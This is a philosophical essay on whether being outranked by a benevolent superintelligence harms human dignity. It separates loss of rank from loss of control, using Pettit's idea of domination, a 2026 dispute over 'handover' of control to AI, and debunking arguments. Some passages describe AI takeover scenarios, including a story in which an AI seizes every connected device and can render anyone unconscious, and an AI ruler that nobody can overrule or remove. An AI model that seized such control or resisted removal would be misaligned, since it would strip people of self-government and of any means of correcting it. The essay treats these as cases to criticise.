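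Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, thinks people will have to rebuild every human institution around AI, from think tanks to constitutions. He expects this work to leave them "drenched in meaning" to the point of exhaustion, rather than short of it. He also thinks people will keep valuing some things because a human made them, such as Hegel's philosophy or a Taylor Swift song about being in love. But he expects the rewards for intellectuals like himself to shrink, and he wonders whether his sense that the world should have more people like him is just a "greedy, selfish little intuition".

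Cowen's forecast is a good reply to anyone who expects idleness in the next few decades, but a weaker one to Conti. It describes a long transition in which people remain the bottleneck, and a superintelligence might eventually rebuild institutions better than people could. His point about songs should hold for longer. A machine can write a better song than a woman in love can, but not one that comes from her. This would preserve a role for singers, parents and friends, though probably not for surgeons.

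The argument is stronger when it rests on people's part in history, but it then depends very little on humans being the most capable minds. The people who made history have seldom been the cleverest alive. A machine only as good as an average surgeon, and much cheaper, could end surgery as a vocation long before anything surpassed humanity as a whole. And a superior mind that stayed out of human affairs would leave people's part in history unchanged. Much also depends on who makes the decisions, which was the subject of a separate and heated dispute in 2026 over handing control to AI.

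### How losing first place could harm someone who feels fine

A person might live under a benevolent superintelligence for eighty years without it making a single day worse. Some philosophers hold that things can be bad for people only through their experiences, and if they are right, the argument fails here. Thomas Nagel gave well-known examples against this view in a 1970 essay on death. One is a man whose friends betray him and despise him behind his back but are polite to his face. Another is an intelligent adult who suffers a brain injury and becomes as contented as a well-fed baby. Neither is unhappy, yet most people think something terrible has happened to both.

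Nozick made a similar point with an imaginary machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not merely feel as though they were doing them.

These cases make it plausible that people can be harmed without feeling it. But in each case the person lacks something definite, such as loyal friends, an adult mind or an actual novel. Someone overtaken by a superintelligence still has the same friends, mind and novels, and only how they compare with it has changed. A change like this does not seem to harm Socrates in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where he remarks that within a year he will be shorter than young Theaetetus, without having shrunk, because the boy is growing.

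A change in a person's relations to others can be a harm even when nothing in the person's body or mind changes. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, even if the news took a while to reach her. So the defender of the dignity claim has to show that losing the status of most capable mind is more like being widowed than like becoming shorter than a boy who has grown.

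One way to argue that losing this status is a harm is to say that a relation matters if people care about it. Yudkowsky argues roughly this way, writing that there is "nothing except our own preferences, out of which to construct the Future". He treats people's wish to remain the main characters as highly informative, though not conclusive. On this approach, being surpassed harms those who wish it hadn't happened, but not someone like Fortnow, who would be happy for anyone, human or machine, to settle the P versus NP problem.

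Even for people who do mind, it is unclear that frustrating their wish harms them. Derek Parfit described someone who meets a sick stranger on a journey and strongly hopes that the stranger will recover. If the stranger recovers long afterwards, without the traveller knowing, the traveller's own life has not gone any better. Only wishes about one's own life seem to affect how well it goes. A mathematician's wish to prove a certain theorem is about her own life, but a wish that humans should outrank machines may be more like the traveller's hope.

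Conti defends the claim differently, arguing that if achievement is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, then a world that offers them nothing to achieve is bad for them, however cheerful they are. But the premise is that losing the status is a harm even if the superintelligence serves every other interest, and having something to achieve is one of those interests. Conti could reply that no superintelligence could serve that interest, because its existence makes human work pointless. In that case people are harmed by having nothing to achieve, not by losing their rank. The loss can also benefit others, since a surgeon who got her vocation back would be operating on patients whom the machine would have treated better.

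Yudkowsky's thought experiment comes closer to testing rank alone, since he keeps health, wealth, technology and freedom the same with and without the Minds. But he doesn't also hold constant whether people have something important to do. To test rank alone, we would have to imagine people with hard, necessary work that depends on them, and a far better mind nearby that leaves the work to them. The Narnia example is much less persuasive if Aslan stays out of the battle. Some readers might still prefer a Narnia without him, but people also prefer not to have a taller building next door, and going against such a preference is far from injuring their dignity.

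### Visitors from space

Chesterman suggests comparing the arrival of superintelligence with the debate over what proof of extraterrestrial life would mean for humanity. The comparison can help show whether it matters that people would have made the superior mind themselves.

Distance evidently matters. If a brilliant civilisation a thousand light years away sent a radio signal, humans would still be the most capable minds on Earth. Yudkowsky assumes that such minds exist and objects only to having them on the same playing field. If these aliens instead settled on an uninhabited island on Earth, cured diseases, answered questions and never gave anyone an order, humans would lose first place. They would lose it by the same margin to a benevolent superintelligence that had the same abilities and behaved the same way. If losing first place is a harm in itself, the aliens would do as much of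 this harm as the machine. Someone who would be thrilled by the aliens and humiliated by the machine must have another reason for reacting differently.

One obvious reason to object to losing this status to a machine is that somebody built it and could have decided not to. Yudkowsky says he would not create a sentient superintelligence on his own authority, because that would be "to amputate someone else's destiny". This is a powerful objection to a few people deciding for everyone, but it only concerns how the decision is made. If the whole world voted to build the machine, nobody would have acted without authority, and humans would still come second. Just as a family loses the same house whether lightning or an arsonist burns it down, humans would lose the same status whether or not anyone was to blame.

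A variant of the case separates choosing to be surpassed from building the thing that surpasses us. In it, the visitors send a message first and will come only if people invite them. Humanity could keep its position by declining, just as it could by not building the machine. Anyone who believes that losing the position is a harm has a reason to decline, though the visitors' cures might outweigh that reason. If inviting the visitors seems as bad as building the machine, then it matters that people gave their position away, but not that they built what replaced them.

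If building the machine still seems worse, the reason is probably that the visitors would be living creatures with a history of their own. Nick Bostrom has pointed out that an artificial mind could be far more alien to us than any evolved creature from space, since evolution would have given the creature needs something like ours. Conti says that Claude cannot be anyone's hero because it cannot love knowledge. A visitor who had struggled with a theorem for thirty years could be a hero, and people might find it easier to come second to someone they admired. For Yudkowsky, the visitors would be worse, because they are persons and would take over the leading role, while an unfeeling machine would leave it to humans.

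Some people would find a superior mind easier to accept because humans had made it, and would be proud of it as humanity's offspring. Others would feel Anders's Promethean shame, which nobody could feel toward a mind that humans had not made. The machine's human origin therefore affects how people would feel about it and whether they could blame anyone for it, but it does not make being surpassed a greater loss.

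## Losing status compared with losing control under a benevolent superintelligence

Suppose the clever visitors who settled on an island, cured diseases and answered questions began to give orders as well. They would be no cleverer than before, so humans' rank would not change, but many people who had happily accepted the cures would now feel humiliated. Similarly, a retired engineer may be delighted that his daughter is a better engineer than he ever was, but furious when she takes away his car keys without asking, even if she is right that his eyesight is too poor for driving.

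Some of what people call humiliation at being surpassed may therefore be an objection to having a ruler. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." Primacy can mean being the most capable or having the final say. Ball was criticizing a belief he finds common in the AI industry, that machines will surpass human intelligence and then take increasing control of companies and governments. He wants people to expand their own abilities with AI instead of surrendering control to it, which suggests he cares more about the final say.

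### Four ways to decide about a dam

In a hypothetical case, a government is considering a dam that would supply a city with electricity and flood a valley where 3,000 people live. The AI involved is benevolent in every version of the case. If the dam goes ahead, the villagers will get good new houses.

- **A superior mind rules.** A superintelligence decides to build the dam, and nobody can overrule it or remove it.
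- **A superior mind advises.** A superintelligence predicts the dam's effects better than any engineer could, but parliament votes on the dam and can dismiss the adviser.
- **An equal mind rules.** An AI about as capable as a good civil servant decides to build the dam, and nobody can overrule it or remove it.
- **An equal mind advises.** The same AI writes a report, and parliament votes.

If an AI that is only as intelligent as humans advises the government, government works much as it does now, and it is hard to see how this injures anyone's dignity. Letting the same AI rule plainly does injure people's dignity, even though it hasn't surpassed them. The villagers lose their homes on the orders of an official they can't dismiss, who knows no more than they might have known themselves.

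If the villagers' government only takes advice from a superior intelligence, they may still lose their homes, but the decision is made by people they can argue with and vote out. Prime ministers have long had advisers who understood economics or bombs better than they did, and hardly anyone thinks this demeans the office. A ruler takes away the same control whether it is superior to the villagers or their equal. Its superiority might even make the loss easier to bear, because the villagers would know that the dam was probably a good idea.

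Dignity thus seems injured in the two cases where the AI rules, but not in the two where it advises. This is only a judgement about imaginary cases, and a defender of the dignity claim may feel that a superior adviser also injures people. But they then have to explain what is wrong with such an adviser apart from the danger that it will end up ruling.

### Philip Pettit and the kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has the best-known answer to the objection that a benevolent ruler takes nothing of value from people, since it does what is good for them anyway. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived the ancient Roman idea that to be free is to have no master. Many liberals instead define freedom as the absence of interference. By their definition, a slave whose master never gives an order is free. Pettit thinks this slave is unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the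 master's permission.

Pettit defines domination as being subject to a power that could interfere with one at will, even if it never does. The slave of a kind master still has reason to flatter him and watch his moods. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything she likes, but law and custom allow him to stop her whenever he chooses. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

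Interference doesn't always involve domination. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and ask them to return it only with a day's notice. If you beg for the key tonight and your friend refuses, your friend is interfering with you, but on terms you set and can change. Pettit thinks laws can work this way if citizens share control over them. Whether an AI dominates people therefore depends on whether it could interfere with them and whether they control how it does so.

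*I Did This Without Your Knowledge* (joec, 2026), a short story posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a considerate machine that fails this test. A teenager wakes up to a polite message on his phone from an AI that now controls every connected device on Earth. It assures him that his family is safe, offers high wages for human labour and imposes no penalty for declining. It can also make anyone unconscious instantly, and adds, "I expect that I'll seldom use this capability without warning." Even if the AI never used this power, on Pettit's account it would still dominate everyone. It doesn't mention its intelligence in these first messages, and they would be just as chilling if it were no cleverer than the boy.

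Critics think Pettit counts the mere possibility of interference as a loss of freedom. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer imagined a giant who is stronger, faster and more intelligent than all his neighbours and could easily rule them. He doesn't want to, and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours' freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere, so a sufficiently gentle giant takes away almost none of it. If Kramer is right, a reliably benevolent superintelligence would leave people nearly as free as before.

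Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that by Pettit's standard nobody could ever be free, since enough of a person's neighbours could always gang up on them. Defenders of Pettit answer that scattered neighbours don't yet have power over anyone, because they would first have to agree on a plan and any of them might refuse. This answer doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which could act without persuading anyone.

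A machine's kindness might also be more dependable than a master's, because a master's mood can change. People would have the kind of control that Pettit requires if they could inspect and correct the AI's motives, but if they could only trust that its character would never change, they would still depend on its goodwill, as Nora depends on her husband's, even if the AI's was more reliable. This seems a real loss even if Kramer is right about the word "freedom", because people would have no remedy if they disagreed with the AI about what was good for them. It also fits the idea of justified humiliation, since Margalit counts taking away people's basic control over their lives as one way of humiliating them.

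Kramer's giant also complicates the dam example, because a superintelligence that only advised parliament but could seize power whenever it liked would dominate people on Pettit's account. People therefore remain in control under a superior adviser only if something other than its good nature keeps it from taking over.

### The dispute over handover

This problem became a public quarrel in October 2026, when Scott Alexander, an essayist widely read in Silicon Valley, published "Against Against Handover" on his blog. A handover would deliberately give AI systems lasting control over the direction of human affairs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Alexander distinguishes this idea from successionism, the view that AI should rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think AI rulers might serve those interests best. Alexander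 sketches five versions, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "God". In the "God" version, people who had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was on their side would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Alexander treats government as a service, which citizens should judge by its quality, as they judge a water company. He thinks people object to handing over control because of a nationalist wish to feel that their own group is on top. If he is right, people who say they are defending self-government are really defending their status.

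Nationalists have indeed rejected good service. Manuel Quezon, later president of the Philippines, said under American rule that he would prefer a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. But he wasn't asking for Filipinos to rule or outrank Americans. People can want nobody above them without wanting a higher rank than anyone else. The comparison with a water company also leaves out the regulator. Customers can complain to a regulator about a water company, but after a handover the AI would be the regulator too.

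Alexander's view is more persuasive about individuals. A single voter among tens of millions controls almost nothing today and so would have little influence to lose. But voters together would lose the power to dismiss a government.

Teslo (2026) replied to Alexander in *Handing over humanity*. She describes an employee of a big AI company who calmly expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity for ever. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that people would be living comfortably in a civilisation "whose direction is no longer ours to decide". She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. These objections are about control and would apply even to an AI of ordinary intelligence. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another, which is a worry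 about losing a role.

A worldwide vote in favour of handover would answer the objection about consent, but not the one about self-determination. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later use of it. A lasting handover would go further, because it would also bind people born after the vote.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports survey results that help to separate concern about control from concern about status. The polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 American adults. It found that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. If people cared mainly about rank, we would expect them to object to the existence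 of superior machines about as much as to being ruled by them. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but many of the 45 per cent were probably thinking of danger, so the share who object to losing rank itself may be even smaller.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) writes, "I do not consent." Some of his complaints are about achievement and about everyone starting to sound alike, which have little to do with government. A friend who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue* set a new record for a computer-assisted run of the game after instructing Claude for a couple of days. Zhou also sat through a talk whose slides Claude had obviously written.

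He opposes handover for other reasons. He is about to become a father, and he fears that powerful men will hand a machine "the pen that writes the story of our species". This is a demand for control rather than status, because an author needs the pen but doesn't need to be the best writer. He also argues that no single power deserves trust. In his view, every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, and no ruler can satisfy them all. A permanent peace would therefore leave permanent losers, "who are right to reject their own disempowerment". The same argument applies to a human emperor, so it isn't about status either.

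Zhou's argument also raises a problem for the idea of a benevolent ruler. An AI can promote health and safety without offending many people, but a ruler also has to settle conflicts between groups. If a city wants a dam for electricity and villagers want to keep their valley, there may be no decision that is simply good for humans. An AI that only advises can leave that decision to the people involved.

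In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) also opposes handover, but he thinks the alternatives he has seen from its other opponents would either be worse or soon fall apart. The only plan he knows of that avoids handover and isn't at least as doomed is not to build superintelligence. In *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes, "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." Someone who thought a superior mind degrading in itself would also want nobody to build one, but Mowshowitz wants this because he expects any superintelligence to end up in charge.

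*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a takeover or a deliberate decision. States and companies have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI did the work and generated the tax revenue, officials would have less reason to listen to citizens, and anyone who insisted on using human staff would lose to competitors who didn't. Parliament might still vote on the dam, but its vote would have less effect each year.

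By late November, AI company leaders were also denouncing the handover of control to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic thought superintelligent systems should take over some decisions that humans now make. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a particular job, such as designing a cancer drug.

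Several people doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, cites a 2023 Anthropic slide that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and says that nobody voted to replace people with machines. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds other Anthropic leaders much more explicit. Mowshowitz, however, thinks the denial matches everything Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. The dispute is about who will govern, and both Amodei and his critics assume that the machines will become extremely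 capable.

### Mothers, children and pets

At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them. He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity.

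The comparison is reassuring about status, because a baby is far less capable than its mother and nobody thinks this humiliates the baby. But Hinton uses "control" loosely. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't decide where the family lives or who looks after it. The baby has influence because its mother cares, which in Pettit's terms makes it dependent on her goodwill. Human parents also answer to courts and relatives, whereas nobody might be able to restrain an artificial mother.

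Children also grow up, and a good mother prepares her child to manage without her, giving up authority as the child learns. If she still chose her son's job and friends when he was fifty, he would have reason to feel humiliated, even if she always chose well and he was the cleverer of the two. Under a lasting handover, people would stay in his position. An AI that helped people to develop and then gave control back would be a better parent than one that looked after them for ever, but that would be a temporary guardianship rather than a lasting handover.

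Others compare humanity's future with the life of a pet. According to Parekh, Elon Musk feared in 2015 that humans would become an AI's pet Labrador, and by 2026 had come to accept it. A Labrador with a kind owner has a good life, and the arrangement doesn't insult it because, unlike people, it has no plans for its life beyond what the owner can provide. People can object when someone overrides their plans. An owner may also have a dog neutered, give it away or have it put down. A pet that was cleverer than a human and had no owner with such powers would be something like a cat that comes and goes as it pleases, and the comparison would be much less troubling.

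### If people keep control

Suppose people do secure control. The superintelligence only advises, they can dismiss it, and it cannot take over. One remaining worry is that their control would be empty because its advice was so good. Say that in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions the AI is right 990 times and parliament, judging alone, is right 800 times, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 206 times, and the AI will be right in 198 of those cases. If parliament regularly overruled the AI when they disagreed, it would be wrong in 96 per cent of those cases and people might die as a result, so sensible members would soon stop overruling it.

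This calculation applies only to questions whose right answer doesn't depend on what people want. The AI might know better than anyone whether the dam will leak. But whether cheaper electricity is worth drowning a valley depends partly on what the city and the villagers care about, and they keep their authority over that question even if they take the AI's advice on engineering. Similarly, a patient's refusal of an operation still counts even though her surgeon knows far more than she does. People could still get into the habit of asking the AI what to want. That would be a real loss of self-government, but they could resist it without becoming the most capable minds again.

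People might also lose their vocations to a machine that had no power over them, as Conti fears for surgeons. If people kept control, they could remedy this by reserving some work for humans, though patients would be worse off.

That leaves only the fact of coming second. The four cases give no reason to think that this injures anyone's dignity, though they don't prove it harmless, and some people would surely still feel humiliated by even the most obedient adviser. But a complaint about rank alone is much weaker than it seemed when we also imagined the superior mind as a ruler.

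A better reason to care about rank is that it helps people keep control. Humans govern the Earth largely because they are the most capable minds on it, and a being that can outthink its supervisors is hard to supervise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman give human control as the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Like defenders of the dignity claim, they want to preserve humans' relative position, but for the sake of safety and self-government, much as a small country wants its neighbour's army not to grow too large. If someone found another dependable way to keep people in control, this reason for staying ahead would disappear.

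## The reply that the sense of humiliation is a bias

Some people would feel humiliated by a superintelligence even if it cured their diseases, obeyed their parliaments and could never seize power. Sceptics call this feeling a bias, much as Alexander attributes opposition to handover to something like nationalism. But they may mean that the feeling evolved for other purposes, that it is inconsistent with how people feel about cranes and calculators, that it resembles a duke's resentment at losing his title, or that it comes from an ugly tradition of ranking people by intelligence. Each accusation needs its own premises, and showing that nobody has wronged people by surpassing them may not settle whether they are worse off.

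### An instinct made for other rivals

A robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red feathers, although feathers can't steal a territory. Sceptics who appeal to evolution think that people who feel humiliated by machines are making a similar mistake:

1. People believe that coming second to a machine would injure them because they have inherited a strong concern for rank.
2. This concern spread because it helped their ancestors compete with other humans for food, mates and allies, whether or not a low rank injured anyone's dignity.
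3. The belief is therefore unjustified.

This is a debunking argument, an argument that a conviction deserves no trust because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), the Oxford philosopher Guy Kahane divides such arguments into a causal premise about what produced the belief and an epistemic premise that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't lead people towards the truth. One of his examples is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

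Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief it targets is false. Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, imagines Pam, who comes home after a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table, then remembers eating mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. She no longer has a good reason to believe the kangaroo is there, but it still might be. To rule it out, she would need separate evidence, such as a reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent.

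The causal premise is a guess about prehistory. Kahane calls premises of this kind extremely ambitious, though he adds that the details don't matter as long as some such story is likely. The job studies give a reason to doubt the premise, because participants felt less threatened by losing their own job to a robot than to another person. If machines simply set off an instinct for rivalry between people, we would expect losing to a machine to hurt about as much as losing to a person.

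The dignity claim is also about the rank of a whole species, so an instinct for group loyalty would explain it better than an instinct for personal rank. Jaquet describes a 1973 experiment in which Michael Billig and Henri Tajfel split people into two groups, told them the split was random, and had them hand out money anonymously. Participants cared more about their group's lead than about how much it received, as if they would rather have 8 coins for their own group and 2 for the other than 10 for each. A benevolent superintelligence would offer humanity something like the second deal, with more of nearly everything but no lead. Someone who refused it only to keep the lead might be showing the same preference, although the sums in the experiment were trivial.

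A harder problem for the sceptic is that evolution also explains many of our other feelings and beliefs. Parents who didn't love their children presumably left fewer descendants, and people who let others cheat them probably did worse than people who got angry. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that coming second is an injury, it seems also to discredit a father's belief that he has a special reason to feed his own child, and a worker's belief that it is unfair to pay her less than the man beside her.

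Kahane thinks the evolutionary argument would also discredit the belief that pain is bad. He returned to this point in *Evolution and impartiality* (2014), a reply to the utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who had used evolution to discredit only people's favouritism towards themselves and those close to them. He argued that they must either give up the belief that suffering is bad as well or accept that their argument fails. The sceptic about humiliation faces the same choice. We call a superintelligence benevolent because it relieves pain and keeps people alive. If evolution discredits our reasons for wanting that, we can no longer say that the machine does anyone any good.

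The sceptic can avoid this problem by appealing to the feeling's bad record instead of its evolutionary origin. Jaquet, who wants to discredit the belief that humans matter more than animals, points out that tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group, has produced many false moral beliefs, including racist ones. The sense of fairness has a better record, and people have used it to correct some of those beliefs. Parental love has led to some nepotism, but hardly anyone thinks it rests on a general mistake. So the sceptic can distrust pride in the rank of one's group without distrusting love and fairness. But this argument applies only to people whose feeling is tribal, and Strogatz's grief for a conversation that began with Archimedes doesn't seem to be.

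Defenders of the dignity claim can answer that they reached it by reflecting and finding good reasons. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that if people sometimes recognise good moral reasons, an explanation of their moral beliefs that leaves this out is incomplete, just as an explanation of competent mathematical beliefs would be if it left out mathematical reasons. Evolution may have given people a rough sense of number, but mathematicians believe there are infinitely many primes because they have a proof.

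This answer helps only those who can state their reasons. Conti has an argument about vocations, and a story about prehistory doesn't refute it. But someone who can say only that it is obviously degrading to come second to a machine is relying on a bare intuition, and Kahane thinks debunking matters most when people have no further reasons to give.

Debunking arguments can apply to both sides of a dispute, so sceptics should also examine the causes of their own belief. People may tell themselves that losing first place is harmless because they see no way to prevent it, or because an AI company pays their salary.

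### Cranes, calculators and cheetahs

A crane lifts more than any person, a calculator is better at long division and a cheetah runs faster, yet few people feel degraded by them. Sceptics argue that a superintelligence would be just one more thing that outperforms people at something, so it is inconsistent to feel degraded by it and not by the others.

Some people did mind being surpassed by earlier machines. In the American ballad "John Henry", a railway worker proud of his hammer races a steam drill, beats it and dies of the effort. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title for people who did sums all day, and some of them may have had mixed feelings about a machine that took both their work and its name. People seem to mind when a machine beats them at the work they live by, which for most people isn't lifting or long division.

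Defenders can therefore reply that people identify with thought in a way they don't with speed. A man overtaken by a bus thinks of it as faster than his legs, but when someone outreasons him, he feels that they have outdone *him*. Carl Linnaeus named the species for its wisdom when he called it *Homo sapiens*, or wise human, in 1758. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* puts the worry as a question: "What's left for Homo sapiens if its eponymous unique selling point is usurped?"

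This reply answers the charge of inconsistency. A chef can mind that the restaurant next door has a better cook without minding that it has a better plumber. But the reply only explains why being outdone at thinking hurts, and doesn't show that it harms dignity. A man who identifies with his thick hair will be upset if he goes bald, but he won't have lost any dignity.

Thinking matters more than hair. People use it to decide what to care about, and someone who lost the ability altogether would lose most of what made their life their own. But a superintelligence wouldn't take away anyone's ability to think, any more than cranes have weakened people's arms. Most reasons for valuing thought are reasons for being able to think, and few are reasons for doing it better than anything else on Earth. People easily confuse having a good mind with having the best one, though nobody makes that mistake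 about strong arms.

Two differences between a crane and a superintelligence remain. The first is that a superintelligence might decide what to build, which a crane doesn't do. But that is a difference in control, and a superintelligence that only advised people wouldn't decide either. The second is that when machines took over the lifting, people could still take pride in their minds, as they did after the blows Freud described, but they may have no similar source of pride left if machines surpass their minds too. Noema observes that AI researchers mostly use "intelligence" to mean something rational and goal-directed, and leave out play, bodily skill and usually emotion. People might take pride in those instead, but it would be rash to count on machines staying out of them.

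### Dukes, voters and record holders

In June 1790 the French National Assembly abolished hereditary nobility, and many dukes and counts felt deeply injured. Some Swiss men presumably felt something milder in 1971, when women gained the right to vote in national elections and the weight of each man's vote fell by roughly half. A man who complained would have been right that he had lost influence, but nobody had wronged him, because he had never been entitled to the women's share.

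Sceptics think humanity is in a similar position. They argue that people have been at the top for so long that they take their rank for granted and would mistake losing it for an injury, though they might never have chosen it if they didn't already hold it.

The comparison overlooks how the dukes and the Swiss men held their positions. French nobles were largely exempt from the main direct tax, so peasants paid more of it, and Swiss women had to obey laws they couldn't vote on. But humans took nothing from machines by being the most capable minds on Earth, because there was no cleverer machine to keep down. In this respect, humanity is more like the oldest person in the world, who harms nobody by holding that title.

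Humanity's record isn't entirely innocent. In his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams says the gap between people and their nearest relatives is so wide because other human-like species disappeared, "probably with our assistance". People have also used their abilities to farm and hunt other animals. If those were wrongs, the wrong was in killing and confining, and being outranked by a machine wouldn't put it right. The comparison with dukes would be much stronger if people built machines that mattered morally for their own sake, and then held them back to stay ahead.

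Williams also notices that most critically minded people dislike group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He leaves open why they do. If they are right, pride in being human could become more acceptable if a machine ruled humans. It looks like a duke's pride while humans are dominant, but it might then look more like the pride of a small nation inside an empire.

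So humans can fairly reject the comparison with dukes, but this doesn't give them a grievance, because holding a position innocently doesn't give anyone a right to keep it. A sprinter who holds the world record fairly may lose income and be heartbroken when somebody runs faster, but nobody has wronged her. People who claim that the builders of a superintelligence have wronged them need some other ground, such as that the builders decided for everyone without asking.

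### The people who gained from ranking by intelligence

Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge is suspicious of ranking by intelligence. "Intelligence, in other words, is political," he writes in an essay on the history of intelligence, because calling people intelligent or unintelligent has always also been a judgement about what they may do. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces this to Aristotle, who thought men with superior reason were natural masters and people who lacked it were natural slaves. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans cared more about piety and noble birth. The argument from intellect returned in the seventeenth century, when colonial powers needed a reason to rule other peoples.

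Scientists later tried to measure intelligence. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", thought that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent and that society should discourage them from having children. William Stern, Anders's father, coined the term IQ. In America, the psychologist Lewis Terman developed IQ into a tool that he expected to show the superiority of educated white men. In 1923, Carl Brigham used tests of 1.75 million army recruits to rank the "Nordic race" above all others. He then created the first SAT, the American college entrance test, and later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

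Cave uses this history to explain the researcher Kate Crawford's 2016 observation that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. For centuries, he says, such men had justified their position by claiming to be more intelligent than others. If a machine were more intelligent than they are, they would have to either give up their position to it or give up this justification. People outside this elite might worry less, because they already live under others who claim to be superior.

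Cave offers no survey to support this account of who is afraid, so it is only a hypothesis. The American poll in which 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist suggests that the unease extends far beyond an elite, though much of it is probably fear of danger. Contrary to Cave's prediction, people whose grandparents lived under colonial officials, who claimed to govern them for their own good, might be especially wary of another clever and well-meaning ruler.

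Even if only privileged people believed the dignity claim, that would not refute it. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane replies that we would have to find flaws in Marx's reasons to reject what he said about alienation. Similarly, a professor may be right that being surpassed by AI harms human dignity, even if he mourns the human mind's lost rank because he benefited from it.

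Cave's history is more damaging once we separate the two claims behind the old ranking. The first was that some groups were less intelligent than others, and the second was that more intelligent people deserved to rule or mattered more. People who oppose racism usually attack the first claim, which was false, but the second would have been wrong even if the first had been true. A superintelligence really would be more intelligent than humans, so humans could no longer rely on disputing the difference in intelligence.

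Anyone who says that human dignity depends on being the cleverest is accepting the second claim, which supports the conclusion that a cleverer machine would matter more than they do. Nozick argued similarly that if people may eat animals because the animals are less clever, then visitors from space who were as far above humans as humans are above animals could eat humans. Williams doubts that this follows, because meat-eaters may care about how much a cow understands, not about how much less it understands than they do. Like Buchanan's threshold, this answer protects people only if their dignity doesn't depend on being the cleverest.

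Most people who defend human dignity deny that a brilliant person has more of it than a slow one. If they also hold that being surpassed by AI harms dignity, they would have to explain why intelligence matters to dignity when a machine is cleverer than a person but not when another human is. Kateb could say that the stature of the species is separate from the equality of its members. That is consistent, but it implies that a loss of stature for the species would leave each person's equal claim to respect unchanged.

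### Borrowed pride

Most people have never been the best at anything, even on their own street. A bus driver who left school at sixteen has spent his life among people who are better at mathematics, and has never thought that this made him less of a person. If he takes pride in human intelligence, that pride is based on the achievements of Newton, Marie Curie and a few thousand others. He would lose that pride if a machine outdid them, but he would still be able to do everything he could do before.

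Pride borrowed from other people's achievements still has some value. When the first daughter in a family goes to university, her uncle can reasonably be proud even though he passed none of the exams. AI would also leave most of this pride intact. Newton worked out gravity and no later machine can change that, just as a town can be proud of its medieval bridge although engineers now build longer ones. But people would lose the hope of taking pride in new achievements, because humans would probably not make the next great discoveries.

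Borrowed pride may matter most to people who have little to be proud of on their own account, although Cave suggests the opposite. The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in 1935 that poor white workers in the South received a "psychological wage" on top of their low pay, because they could feel superior to black workers. The bus driver might likewise mind more than a professor who has her own achievements to look back on. But the white workers' sense of superiority harmed other people, and few people now think they had a right to it. It would have been better to give them decent pay and respect for their work, and the same may be true for the bus driver.

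### Loyalty to human beings

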